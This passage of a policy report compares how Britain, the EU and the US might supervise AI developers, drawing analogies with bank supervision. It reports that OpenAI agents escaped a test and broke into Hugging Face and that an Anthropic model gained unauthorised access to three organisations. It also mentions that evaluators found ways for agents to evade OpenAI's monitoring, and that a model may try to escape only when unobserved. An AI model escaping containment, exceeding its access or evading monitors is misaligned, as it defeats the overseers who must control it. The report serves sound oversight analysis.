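| No legal right of access to models | The ICO can require technical reports when personal data is involved |
| No independent check on safety claims | The AI Security Institute can test a model if the developer agrees |
| Too little control over training, containment and internal use | Data protection law covers personal data used in training |
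| No duty to show that a model is safe before release | Makers of medical devices must do this for their stated purpose |
| No duty to report incidents | Banks and designated cloud companies report to financial regulators |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Ofcom can ask a court to block some online services |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | No regulator controls the release of a model's weights |
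| Poor arrangements for liability and redress | People can sue, or complain to the ICO about their data |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Employment law protects some disclosures |

The committee proposed laws aimed at known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for individuals, criminal penalties for misuse and an international agreement. Its summary lists the powers that Britain lacks but does not name a body to hold them. The committee also asked the government to explain how existing and new laws would fit together. Banks, hospitals and employers would probably continue to answer to their present regulators, since most of the ten gaps concern what a developer does before or at release.

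The two sets of proposals overlap less than their calls for new law suggest.

| Case | Joint Committee on Human Rights | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's loan assistant | Duties for the developer, the vendor and the bank, and possibly prior approval | A duty on the developer to prevent harm |
| Facial recognition in public places | Prior approval or a ban, depending on the use | Possibly new rights and remedies |
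| A general chatbot that gives medical advice | Duties that depend on the risk | Safety evidence before release and incident reports, if it uses a frontier model |
| An unreleased model that a developer uses internally | A ban if it could cause very serious harm and escape control | Controls on training, containment and internal use |

The Joint Committee's regulator would have a very large job, because thousands of British organisations might use AI in ways that threaten people's rights. If the loan assistant needed prior approval, someone would also have to decide whether it needed approval again each time the developer changed the model. The Business Committee's powers would apply to far fewer companies, most of them abroad. A single body could hold both sets of powers, but its staff would need to understand both unfair dismissal and how to stop an AI agent from leaving a test environment.

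### Whether the AI Security Institute needs legal powers

The government already has a body with considerable expertise in advanced models, the AI Security Institute, which it founded in 2023. But the institute has no power over developers, who let it test their models voluntarily.

Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that by 2024 the institute had been unable to examine some developers' models before release, although companies had agreed to such tests at a summit in November 2023. Two years later, Narayan told the Joint Committee that the institute's access was unparalleled in the world. He had seen no reason to think that changing the institute's legal status would improve that access, but he promised to keep the question under review.

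The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the institute's work invaluable but noted that the institute "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident. It also does not settle what happens "when public and company safety assessments differ". Even if every developer cooperated fully, nobody in Britain could stop the release of a model that the institute found dangerous but its developer considered safe.

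Officials fear that a new regulator would worsen access to developers' models, according to a Guardian report summarised in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). The fear is reasonable, because a developer gets free expert testing from the institute and might share less if the results could lead to a ban. Banks show their supervisors unflattering documents partly because the law requires it, and a bank cannot easily leave the country whose deposits it holds. An American developer, however, could refuse to show its unreleased models to anyone in Britain.

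Keeping the tester and the regulator apart might reduce this danger. The National Cyber Security Centre, which is not a regulator, has agreed to ask for a company's consent before giving the ICO anything the company told it in confidence. The AI Security Institute could make a similar promise while a separate body used legal powers to demand the information it needed. Developers might still suspect that the two would share information. The regulator would also need its own specialists to interpret the test results it asked for.

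### The government's answer in December 2026

Ministers sounded open to new rules in September. A government spokesperson said that "we should not assume" the existing framework would always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the Business Committee's chair, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that by October the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

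The formal reply to the Joint Committee, on 20 November, emphasised the continuing role of specialist regulators. Ten days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that international agreement should come before a British AI law. He hopes to secure a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit in November 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to act sooner, but there is still no timetable for a bill.

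Andy Burnham had just received a warning from the AI Security Institute. He quoted its view that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, although the institute was highly uncertain (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He proposed four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification of developers' safety work, and the use of AI for good. Byrne noted that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's assessment of the company.

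On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Burnham wants outside experts to check developers' work. The two positions are compatible only if developers agree to be checked, or if enough countries require it together.

Reynolds's main concern was that Britain might lose access to the best models, and he said rules were no use with no one to regulate. In the 2023 white paper, ministers had said that existing regulators would do the job better. Reynolds argued instead that Britain might not be strong enough to do more, which would be a reason to avoid a British law even if the regulators were failing.

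He was partly right, since the Business Committee itself accepts that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models beyond the reach of British law. But Google DeepMind, whose staff work on Google's Gemini models, is in London, and Byrne argues that Parliament can set the terms for any AI sold in Britain. Ofcom's experience partly supports his argument. Andrew Breeze, one of its directors, told the Joint Committee that large technology companies had responded encouragingly to online safety regulation, and that small foreign services with little stake in Britain were harder to deal with.

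However, a developer that wanted British customers might accept a safety law but stop voluntarily showing its unreleased models to the AI Security Institute. Britain could also lose access without passing any law, as the American order to suspend two of Anthropic's models showed earlier in the year.

### The practical objections to a new body

A new regulator would compete with existing ones for scarce staff, but building a full AI team at each existing regulator would also be expensive. If all 13 hired as many AI specialists as Ofcom, they would need 780 in total. Most are smaller than Ofcom and could manage with fewer, but a shared team would almost certainly cost less than 13 separate ones. Stephenson thought the government should first fund the existing regulators properly, including for their joint work.

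A new regulator would also take years to set up. Financial regulators took five years to begin overseeing cloud companies after the FPC's conclusion about them, and their task was narrower. In the meantime, existing regulators might put off difficult cases because they expect the new body to handle them soon. This is a good reason to give existing regulators interim powers, but it is a weak argument against ever creating a new one, since the same objection would have applied in 2023.

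Overlap between regulators is harder to avoid. Breeze said that if the government created a coordinating body, Ofcom would want it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise. He mentioned companion and therapy chatbots as cases where responsibilities would need sorting out. A chatbot that comforts a lonely teenager might concern an online safety regulator, a health regulator and an AI regulator, and each could wait for the others to act. The present cooperation forum cannot decide which regulator leads, so that would have to be set in law.

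Some people worry that moving decisions from sector regulators to a new AI body would lose context, because AI specialists would not recognise a bad loan or an unsafe prescription. This is a strong objection to giving a new body those decisions. It is a much weaker objection to a body that checks how developers train, contain and release models, because no existing regulator has expertise in that work.

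### The British approach on the six tests

British regulators' legal powers are weakest when a fault originates with the developer. The ICO is the main exception, but it can act only where personal data is involved. Breeze said Ofcom's powers over AI apply "at the deployment and use-case level", and the same is broadly true of the MHRA, unless a developer makes medical claims for its own model.

British regulators vary too much in expertise to be judged as a group. Ofcom can probably question a technology company's engineers on fairly equal terms, while the Equality and Human Rights Commission struggles to pay for the cases it already has. Narayan mentioned a new fund to help regulators improve their AI skills, but nobody has published evidence that the money has reached the weakest regulators and made them more capable.

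Regulators get little information from developers unless something in their own field entitles them to ask for it. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Onwurah's letter to the government, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents. Two months later, the Business Committee listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting among its ten gaps. Individuals often lack information too, and may not know that AI played any part in a decision about them.

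The clearest failure of the British approach is that no public body has the job of finding out how many banks, hospitals, councils and employers depend on the same model, or of warning the rest when one of them discovers a fault. Financial regulators do survey their own industry. The forum's four members could agree to begin this wider work, but most public services are outside their remits.

Regulators can act firmly against the organisations they oversee, but they can do much less before a product goes on sale. Ofcom can impose large fines and, under the Online Safety Act, ask a court to order internet providers to restrict access to a service, although it had not yet sought such an order when Breeze gave evidence. Neither the EHRC nor the ICO can refuse approval for a new AI system, though companies must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data. The MHRA's rules for medical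 devices are stronger, but a developer can largely avoid them by making no medical claims.

The white paper's promise of a quick start was reasonable, and existing regulators began work without waiting for a new law. They have been much slower in areas their powers don't cover. British police first used live facial recognition in 2016. Ten years later, Stephenson told the committee that the government was only then looking into how to regulate it.

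## The European Union's split between an AI Office and sector supervisors

The European Union has already adopted the division of work that Britain is debating. Under its AI Act of 2024, a central AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models, while national authorities oversee most uses of AI. When a bank or insurer uses AI for a decision that the Act classes as high-risk, the responsible authority is normally its financial supervisor. There is very little evidence yet of how the split works in practice, because the AI Office has been able to enforce developers' duties only since 2 August 2026 and the rules for high-risk uses start in December 2027.

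### Who oversees what

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce developers' duties and requires it to entrust the work to the Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to use this power.

Every developer must document its models, give certain information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) adds that developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyber attacks, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights. None of these duties guarantees that a model will treat loan applicants fairly.

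That guarantee has to come mostly from the rules on high-risk uses, which include scoring people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and choosing job applicants. A company that provides an AI system for one of these uses must manage the system's risks, test it and check its data for bias. The firm that uses the system must follow the instructions and have people monitor it.

Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, the financial supervisor enforces these rules when a financial firm's use of AI is directly connected with its financial services. A recital reproduced in *AI Act Documents* lets supervisors include this enforcement in their existing work. An examiner who already reads a bank's loan files could therefore check its credit-scoring system on the same visit.

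If the bank used the same model to hire staff, the financial supervisor would probably not be responsible, because hiring is not a financial service. The country's general AI authority would usually be responsible instead. The Act therefore provides an overseer for employers' use of AI, while Britain has not assigned one.

### The AI Office's powers and staff

The Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" with a developer about its safety practices. If these are not enough, it can request information, evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a risk, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

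The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for the same access to a model that the developer's own employees have when it evaluates that model. This includes access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logs that would show what the evaluators were doing, which makes it harder to prepare a model for the test. No financial supervisor has comparable access to a developer's model.

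In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It must have initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers.

The largest fine for a developer is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

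The Office is small for this work. Before the powers took effect, EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36 people. Three days later, the Commission was adding 38 people to the Office, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026).

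Even if all 38 joined the safety unit, it would have about 80 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose AI by 2030. That is close to the number of staff the Federal Reserve used for just eight large banks in 2014. Under the amended Act, the Office is to have adequate resources, but only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount will depend on the EU's annual budget negotiations.

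### What the 2026 amendments changed

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the digital omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force six days earlier, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The table compares the original Act with the final text of the amendments, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

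| Subject | Original Act | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring, hiring and other listed high-risk uses | Rules apply from 2 August 2026 | Rules apply from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Rules apply from 2 August 2027 | Rules apply from 2 August 2028 |
| AI systems whose maker also developed the model | The AI Office can supervise them | The AI Office alone supervises them, with exceptions |
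| AI built into very large online platforms and search engines | No special role for the AI Office | The AI Office alone supervises it |

The exceptions include high-risk systems that banks and insurers provide as part of their financial services. If a bank trained its own general-purpose model and used it to score borrowers, the financial supervisor would still oversee the scoring.

For systems that it alone supervises, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover, five times the ceiling under DORA.

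The high-risk rules will cover a system already in use on 2 December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore launch a scoring system in November 2027 and keep it outside the rules for years. It is unclear whether a developer's new version of the underlying model would count as a significant change to the bank's system. If it did not, the system's behaviour could change considerably without bringing it under the Act.

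### How countries assigned the financial role

In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, leads on the AI Act, while the financial supervisor BaFin covers financial AI, according to the compliance guide *Market Surveillance (EU AI Act)*. In Sweden, a government inquiry proposed a similar arrangement in October 2025, with the telecoms regulator coordinating and the financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen, responsible for finance. The Act lets a country give the financial role to an authority other than the financial supervisor if it ensures coordination, but neither arrangement uses that option.

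Many countries were slow to name any authorities. The original deadline was 2 August 2025. The omnibus cites this delay and the late arrival of technical standards among the reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. In late July 2026 the European Commission was still reminding governments that enforcement depended on properly designated and adequately resourced authorities.

Financial supervisors have an advantage because they already have examiners and legal powers over banks. If a country is late in appointing its AI authorities, its financial supervisor can still ask a bank about its lending, though perhaps not under the AI Act.

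### An unfair credit score

Suppose a German bank launches a new scoring system in January 2028, after the high-risk rules begin. The bank built the system on a rented general-purpose model, which reads applicants' bank statements and descriptions of their work. A flaw in the model makes the system underrate jobs described in imperfect German, so applicants born abroad get lower scores than others with the same income and job.

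BaFin could require the bank to hand over its documentation and the data it used to develop the system. It could also submit pairs of applications that differed only in the quality of the German and compare the scores. If the scores differed, BaFin would have good evidence of unfair treatment without needing access to the model's internals. It could then make the bank correct the system or stop using it.

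BaFin might need the developer's own test results to judge whether the bank should have noticed the problem, or whether new instructions would solve it. The bank would ask for them first. The Act requires a supplier and the maker of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information the maker needs, and the omnibus lets authorities fine companies that break this duty, which should help small banks in particular. It is less clear whether BaFin could fine a developer for this or would have to leave it to the AI Office.

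If the developer still refused, BaFin could use the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 75*. It would have to explain why it could not finish its investigation without the information and show that it had made "all appropriate efforts" to get it. The AI Office would then enforce access and, within 30 days of the request, pass on whatever it considered relevant.

The case could stall even if everyone followed this procedure:

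- BaFin might spend months on "appropriate efforts" before it could ask, because the article does not define them.
- The AI Office decides what is relevant, although BaFin knows more about lending. A general test of the model's language skills might look irrelevant to the Office but be exactly what BaFin needed.
- The developer may never have tested how its model rates jobs described in imperfect German, so there would be nothing to hand over. The Office could test the model itself, but it would need staff time and some help from BaFin to design a realistic test.
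- The developer may have broken no rule. If its documentation was complete, the Office could probably act only if the flaw amounted to a systemic risk, which one bank's unfair scores would hardly show.

BaFin will most likely make the bank fix or abandon its system while the developer keeps selling the same model. A recruitment company in France might use the model to rank job applicants and reproduce the flaw. The Act allows authorities to investigate jointly with the AI Office's support, but someone must first suspect that the two cases are connected.

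If the bank is one of the largest in the euro area, the European Central Bank supervises its financial soundness, but BaFin still handles the AI Act. Under the Act, BaFin should promptly give the ECB any information relevant to its work. Unfair scores could be relevant because a bank that misjudges foreign-born borrowers may also be misjudging credit risk.

The responsibilities shift if the bank obtains its scoring system in another way.

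| How the bank gets the system | Who oversees the bank's use | Who oversees the system's maker | Who oversees the model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds it on a rented model | BaFin | BaFin, since the bank is the maker | AI Office |
| Buys it from an independent software vendor | BaFin | Probably BaFin | AI Office |
| Buys it from the model's developer | BaFin | AI Office | AI Office |

When a bank buys a system from the model's developer, the AI Office oversees both the model and the system. If BaFin suspected a fault in the system itself, it would have to send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office could take four months to say whether it would act. BaFin could restrain the bank in the meantime, but not buyers outside finance.

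Only some of the loan assistant's work would come under the high-risk rules. Its draft recommendations probably count as assessing creditworthiness, but its answers about loan terms do not. For those answers, the Act mainly requires that applicants know they are dealing with a machine. Existing consumer law would have to deal with the loan terms the assistant misstated.

### Overlap with banking law

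Banks already have to manage their credit models under banking law, so the AI Act could duplicate that work. The European Banking Authority compared the two sets of rules in November 2025 and found no significant contradictions. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports the authority's view that the AI Act complements existing duties to manage risks, keep records and report technology incidents. The authority saw no need for new or revised guidelines, although banks might have to fit the AI Act into their existing procedures.

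Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* argues that rules may fit together badly even when they do not contradict each other. A bank that satisfies its ordinary supervisor does not automatically comply with the AI Act. It may also struggle to tell whether an older statistical scoring method counts as AI.

The law firm has a point, because the two sets of rules protect different people. Under banking law, supervisors mainly check whether a score predicts repayment well enough to keep the bank safe, while the AI Act also protects the rejected applicant. A score that is accurate on average could cause the bank little trouble yet be consistently wrong about a small group. Having one supervisor enforce both sets of rules should make such errors easier to notice, provided its examiners look for unfairness as well as losses. Few authorities in the Cambridge survey collected data on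 discrimination.

### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office had been very cooperative until then. The Office now expected developers to have their documentation ready, and asked those with the most advanced models additional questions about systemic risk.

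Pressure increased after two incidents that summer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman said of the AI Act that "it's not just a set of rules on paper anymore", and that he mentioned recalling models as a last resort.

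Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's summary in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Virkkunen did not name the companies, but said the Office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

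Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission could answer that a developer's duty to manage systemic risk continues after release, and Stan notes that one of the models involved was OpenAI's flagship. That argument would be much weaker for a model the developer had never released. If the exemption applies, the AI Office has less power over unreleased models than its remit suggests.

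The dispute would not affect the German lending case, since the bank rents a released model. The requests Virkkunen described also show little about how the Office would work with a financial supervisor, because they concern developers' own conduct. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any fine or restriction against a developer, or any use of the procedure for passing information to a national authority.

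### Whether the split puts the work in the right place

The case for the split is that each body does what it knows best. BaFin can recognise an unfair lending decision, but its present staff could not evaluate a frontier model. The AI Office can demand access to the model but has no particular knowledge of credit.

Critics can point to a gap between the AI Office and sector supervisors such as BaFin, Germany's financial regulator. BaFin may be able to prove that applicants were treated unfairly but have no power over the AI developer that caused it, while the AI Office has power over the developer but may find that the developer breached no duty. More staff would not solve this, because the gap is in the developer's legal duties. Requiring developers to investigate and correct serious faults that a sector supervisor had confirmed would narrow it considerably.

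The gap in oversight is still smaller than in Britain or the United States, where bank supervisors have no AI regulator to consult. The AI Office also lets companies that build on a model report its developer. A bank could do this without waiting for BaFin, although it might hesitate to report a supplier it depends on.

### The EU's split and the six tests

The AI Office and sector supervisors together have good legal reach. The AI Act covers a bank that uses an AI system, the maker of that system and the developer of the underlying model. Many developers are in California, but this is less of a problem because access to models matters more than access to buildings. The main uncertainty is the Act's exemption for research and testing.

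The AI Office has more technical expertise than most financial supervisors. Most of its safety unit has a technical background, an Oxford computer scientist advises it, and it can consult a panel of 60 independent experts. Anthropic has offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos. But the Office has not yet published an evaluation that found a fault the developer had missed, and financial supervisors still have to learn how to examine AI for bias.

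Developers must answer the AI Office's requests, which gives the Office much more reliable access to information than Britain's voluntary arrangements provide. The 30-day procedure could extend that advantage to financial supervisors. But a supervisor can use the procedure only after it has found a problem and tried to solve it alone, so BaFin would not learn this way that a new version of a model had begun to behave differently.

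No authority has a complete view of which companies use which AI models. The AI Office can ask a developer who its customers are, and financial supervisors can ask banks which models they use. The Office is the obvious body to combine the answers across industries, but it has no clear duty to keep a combined record, and a developer may not know every company that uses its model through a vendor.

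This arrangement provides the strongest enforcement powers of any examined so far, since the Commission can fine a developer or order its model withdrawn from the whole EU market. These powers may be too strong to use for ordinary faults. Withdrawing a model because it underrates some of a bank's loan applicants would disrupt thousands of firms that use it for something else, so the financial supervisor would probably restrict the bank instead.

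The AI Office sent requests within three weeks of gaining its powers over developers, but the law has been slow to take effect. Those powers began two years after the Act entered into force, and the high-risk rules will take another sixteen months.

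## Proposals to supervise AI developers as banks are supervised

The EU's AI Office learns what developers are doing mostly by sending them questions. Some researchers want one authority to have standing access to developers' records, systems and staff, as examiners have at the largest banks, and the discretion to intervene before any harm occurs. No country has such a body, but in autumn 2026 two American developers gave outside evaluators access on partly similar terms, and several proposals in Congress include parts of the idea.

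### Why an annual audit may be too slow

Wills would prohibit a company from training a model with more than a set amount of computing power unless it submitted to supervision. The company would then report regularly on its activities, safety measures and test results, and supervisors could ask for more information or sit in on internal meetings. At first they would mostly spread good safety practice from one developer to another. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence.

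*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay by Bennett that draws on Wills's work, describes what these supervisors might examine. They could start with logs of a model's answers and the reasoning it writes out before answering. They could also test a version of the model without the usual safety restrictions, or inspect its internals. As a rule of thumb, Bennett suggests they should see whatever the developer's own safety team relies on, or ought to rely on.

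Both proposals call for supervision rather than fixed rules because rules quickly become outdated. A law that required developers to pass a particular test would achieve little once every new model passed it. A company that knows exactly what an audit will cover can also prepare for that and neglect the rest, which is harder if a supervisor may ask about anything.

Audits can also come too late. If a developer finishes a model in January, starts using it to write the company's research code in February and releases it in July, a test before release would come after months of internal use. An annual audit in December would come ten months after that use began. Bennett warns that in the meantime the model could escape, be stolen or make its successors less safe. The escape of OpenAI's agents from a test in July 2026 supports the concern.

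Continuous supervision is expensive, and it gives officials so much discretion that they may act arbitrarily and companies may not know how to comply. Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), therefore accepts supervision only where no other kind of regulation could achieve the aim. The loan assistant's wrong terms would not justify supervising AI developers, because consumer law and ordinary bank examiners can already deal with them.

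Wills also wants the supervisor to concentrate on the most serious risks and leave other matters to other regulators. Otherwise, complaints about bias, privacy and misleading chatbots would probably take up most of the staff's time, because they would arrive every day and a catastrophe might never happen. Bennett agrees, but adds that other regulators must then be clearly responsible for those problems. A dedicated authority with such a narrow focus would therefore depend on sector supervisors to do nearly everything else.

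### What Silicon Valley Bank's examiners knew

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. More than 90% of its deposits exceeded the deposit insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose.

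Federal Reserve examiners saw many of the bank's problems. In November 2021 they issued six findings about its liquidity, its ability to pay depositors who want their money back. In May 2022 they criticised its board, risk management and internal audit. That August they downgraded its governance and started work on an informal agreement that would commit the bank to fixing the problems. In November they criticised how it modelled interest rate risk.

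On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. California's regulator closed it on the morning of 10 March. By then the Federal Reserve had spent more than seven months on an informal agreement with the bank and had not delivered it.

The Federal Reserve's review found that supervisors, besides acting slowly, had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was. Staff described pressure to gather more evidence before acting. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Federal Reserve's procedures for taking stronger action were often unclear.

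These examiners had the access and discretion that Wills and Bennett want for AI, and they chose to wait. The bank collapsed sixteen months after the first liquidity findings. The case is strong evidence that access is not enough, but weaker evidence against supervision in general, because a bank that quietly corrects a fault after an examiner's warning does not make the news.

One remedy is to give regulators less discretion. Since 1991 American law has required them to take specific steps when a bank's capital, roughly the cushion that absorbs its losses, falls below set levels. However, the law did not help with Silicon Valley Bank, whose official capital figures looked healthy. Accounting rules let the bank exclude from those figures about $15 billion of losses on bonds it planned to keep until they matured, when its equity was about $16 billion.

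AI has no such figure, even a flawed one. The test in the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main frontier AI bill in Congress, is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits of $5 billion a year and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, an expected loss of $1 billion, but fails if the chance is 1 in 100, an expected loss of $10 billion. Nobody can currently measure the risk well enough to tell these two cases apart.

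An AI supervisor would therefore have even more room for judgement than bank examiners, and more excuses to delay. Specific events could partly replace a capital ratio as the trigger for supervisory action. For example, a law could require the supervisor to decide within a week whether to restrict a model that had escaped a test environment. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to report such events but does not require anyone to act on the reports.

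### Closeness, pay and borrowed information

Supervisors who spend years with one company may begin to share its views, or hope to work there. Bennett accepts that this problem, known as regulatory capture, is worse under supervision than under other kinds of regulation. Much of the work is confidential, so outsiders would struggle to notice if a supervisor had become too lenient.

Wills's remedies include moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, making them wait before they can join a company they supervised, and examining one issue across several companies. Five years is longer than ChatGPT has existed, so an AI authority would have to move people sooner. But with each move it would lose some of the detailed knowledge of a company that makes this kind of supervision valuable. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, supervisors who leave would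 also have few potential employers other than the companies they had supervised.

Pay would make recruitment difficult. Congress lets the main bank regulators set salaries outside the ordinary civil service scale, but AI developers can offer their best researchers far more than any public agency. Wills hopes that public service and authority will attract some of them. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a government can hire capable people, but it does not have to keep them for decades, as a banking supervisor does to build experience.

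Even an expert team would depend on the company for much of its information. A few dozen supervisors cannot read everything that thousands of employees write, so they would mostly read what the company had already sorted. Employees could also discuss worrying matters without writing them down. Bennett replies that regulators face this problem under every other form of regulation too, usually with less information. That is a good argument against relying on annual audits alone, but it does not show that a supervisor would learn enough.

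An AI model may behave differently when it is being inspected, a problem bank examiners do not face with loans. The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) points out that training a model to stop trying to escape may instead teach it to try only when nobody is watching. Incident reports would fall whether the model had stopped trying or had learned to try only when unobserved.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

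In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own employees. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners. In mid-November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | Resident bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
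|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | The law | The company's consent | The company's consent |
| What they can see | Almost any record, and staff at every level | Roughly what an employee can see | What the agreed scope covers |
| What they can publish | Almost nothing about a particular bank | Their own reports; Anthropic cannot veto them but can require narrow redactions | Their own findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
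| What they can make the company do | Correct a fault, using their agency's powers | Nothing | Nothing |

The evaluators can tell the public much more than a bank examiner can, which may partly make up for the evaluators' lack of legal power. In October METR reported on the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, had tested it for three weeks with deep access. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that when the testing began, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model is trained by trial and error. OpenAI says it now monitors every such run for its most capable models. The report is better evidence of technical expertise in AI than most financial supervisors can offer.

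In a second case, on 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It judged that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A regulator relying on self-assessment would miss that kind of error. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

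The company's reason is plausible, and a bank examiner would also have kept such evidence secret. But the examiner's agency would have the full report and could act on it. METR can only publish the report without that evidence and hope that the company, its customers or a legislature responds.

The arrangements also depend on the developers' goodwill, because no law obliges OpenAI or Anthropic to renew them. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss an examiner it dislikes. An evaluator that wanted to keep its access might soften a criticism without being asked. METR's presence at both companies could help it notice a problem they share, if its confidentiality terms let it compare them.

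### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department but leave most of the examining to licensed private organisations, called independent verification organisations. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the House sent the bill to committee on 23 July 2026.

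The bill places more duties on larger companies. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer must also hire a verifier if, over three years, it has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The Canary Institute estimates that this requirement covers about five companies. The revenue and spending tests bring the bill somewhat closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's view that the law should cover large developers as companies, but the bill still uses a model's computing power to decide who is covered at all.

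A verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's release, development or internal use. The first order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding.

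The bill divides the bank examiner's job between a verifier, which sees the evidence, and the Secretary, who has the power to act. For a weakness that is serious but not an imminent catastrophe, the verifier recommends a correction and the developer must reply within 14 days. The bill itself sets no penalty for a developer that replies honestly and changes nothing, although later regulations could require some corrections. The developer chooses its verifier, which must be independent of the AI industry and can lose its licence for poor work.

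The Canary Institute complains that the government would have no power to investigate, which is mostly right for smaller developers but overstated for the largest. For those, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment and read the verifier's full report and supporting material. The institute's complaint about funding is stronger, because the bill appropriates no money and the fees it allows would cover only the cost of registering developers. According to LawAI, a legal research group, an earlier draft would have given $100 million a year to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

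The bill does not mention banking supervisors and would not change their ordinary work. An examiner could still make a bank switch off the loan assistant for quoting wrong terms, and state supervisors could still regulate how banks use AI. The bill would mainly stop states from imposing new duties on developers about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets.

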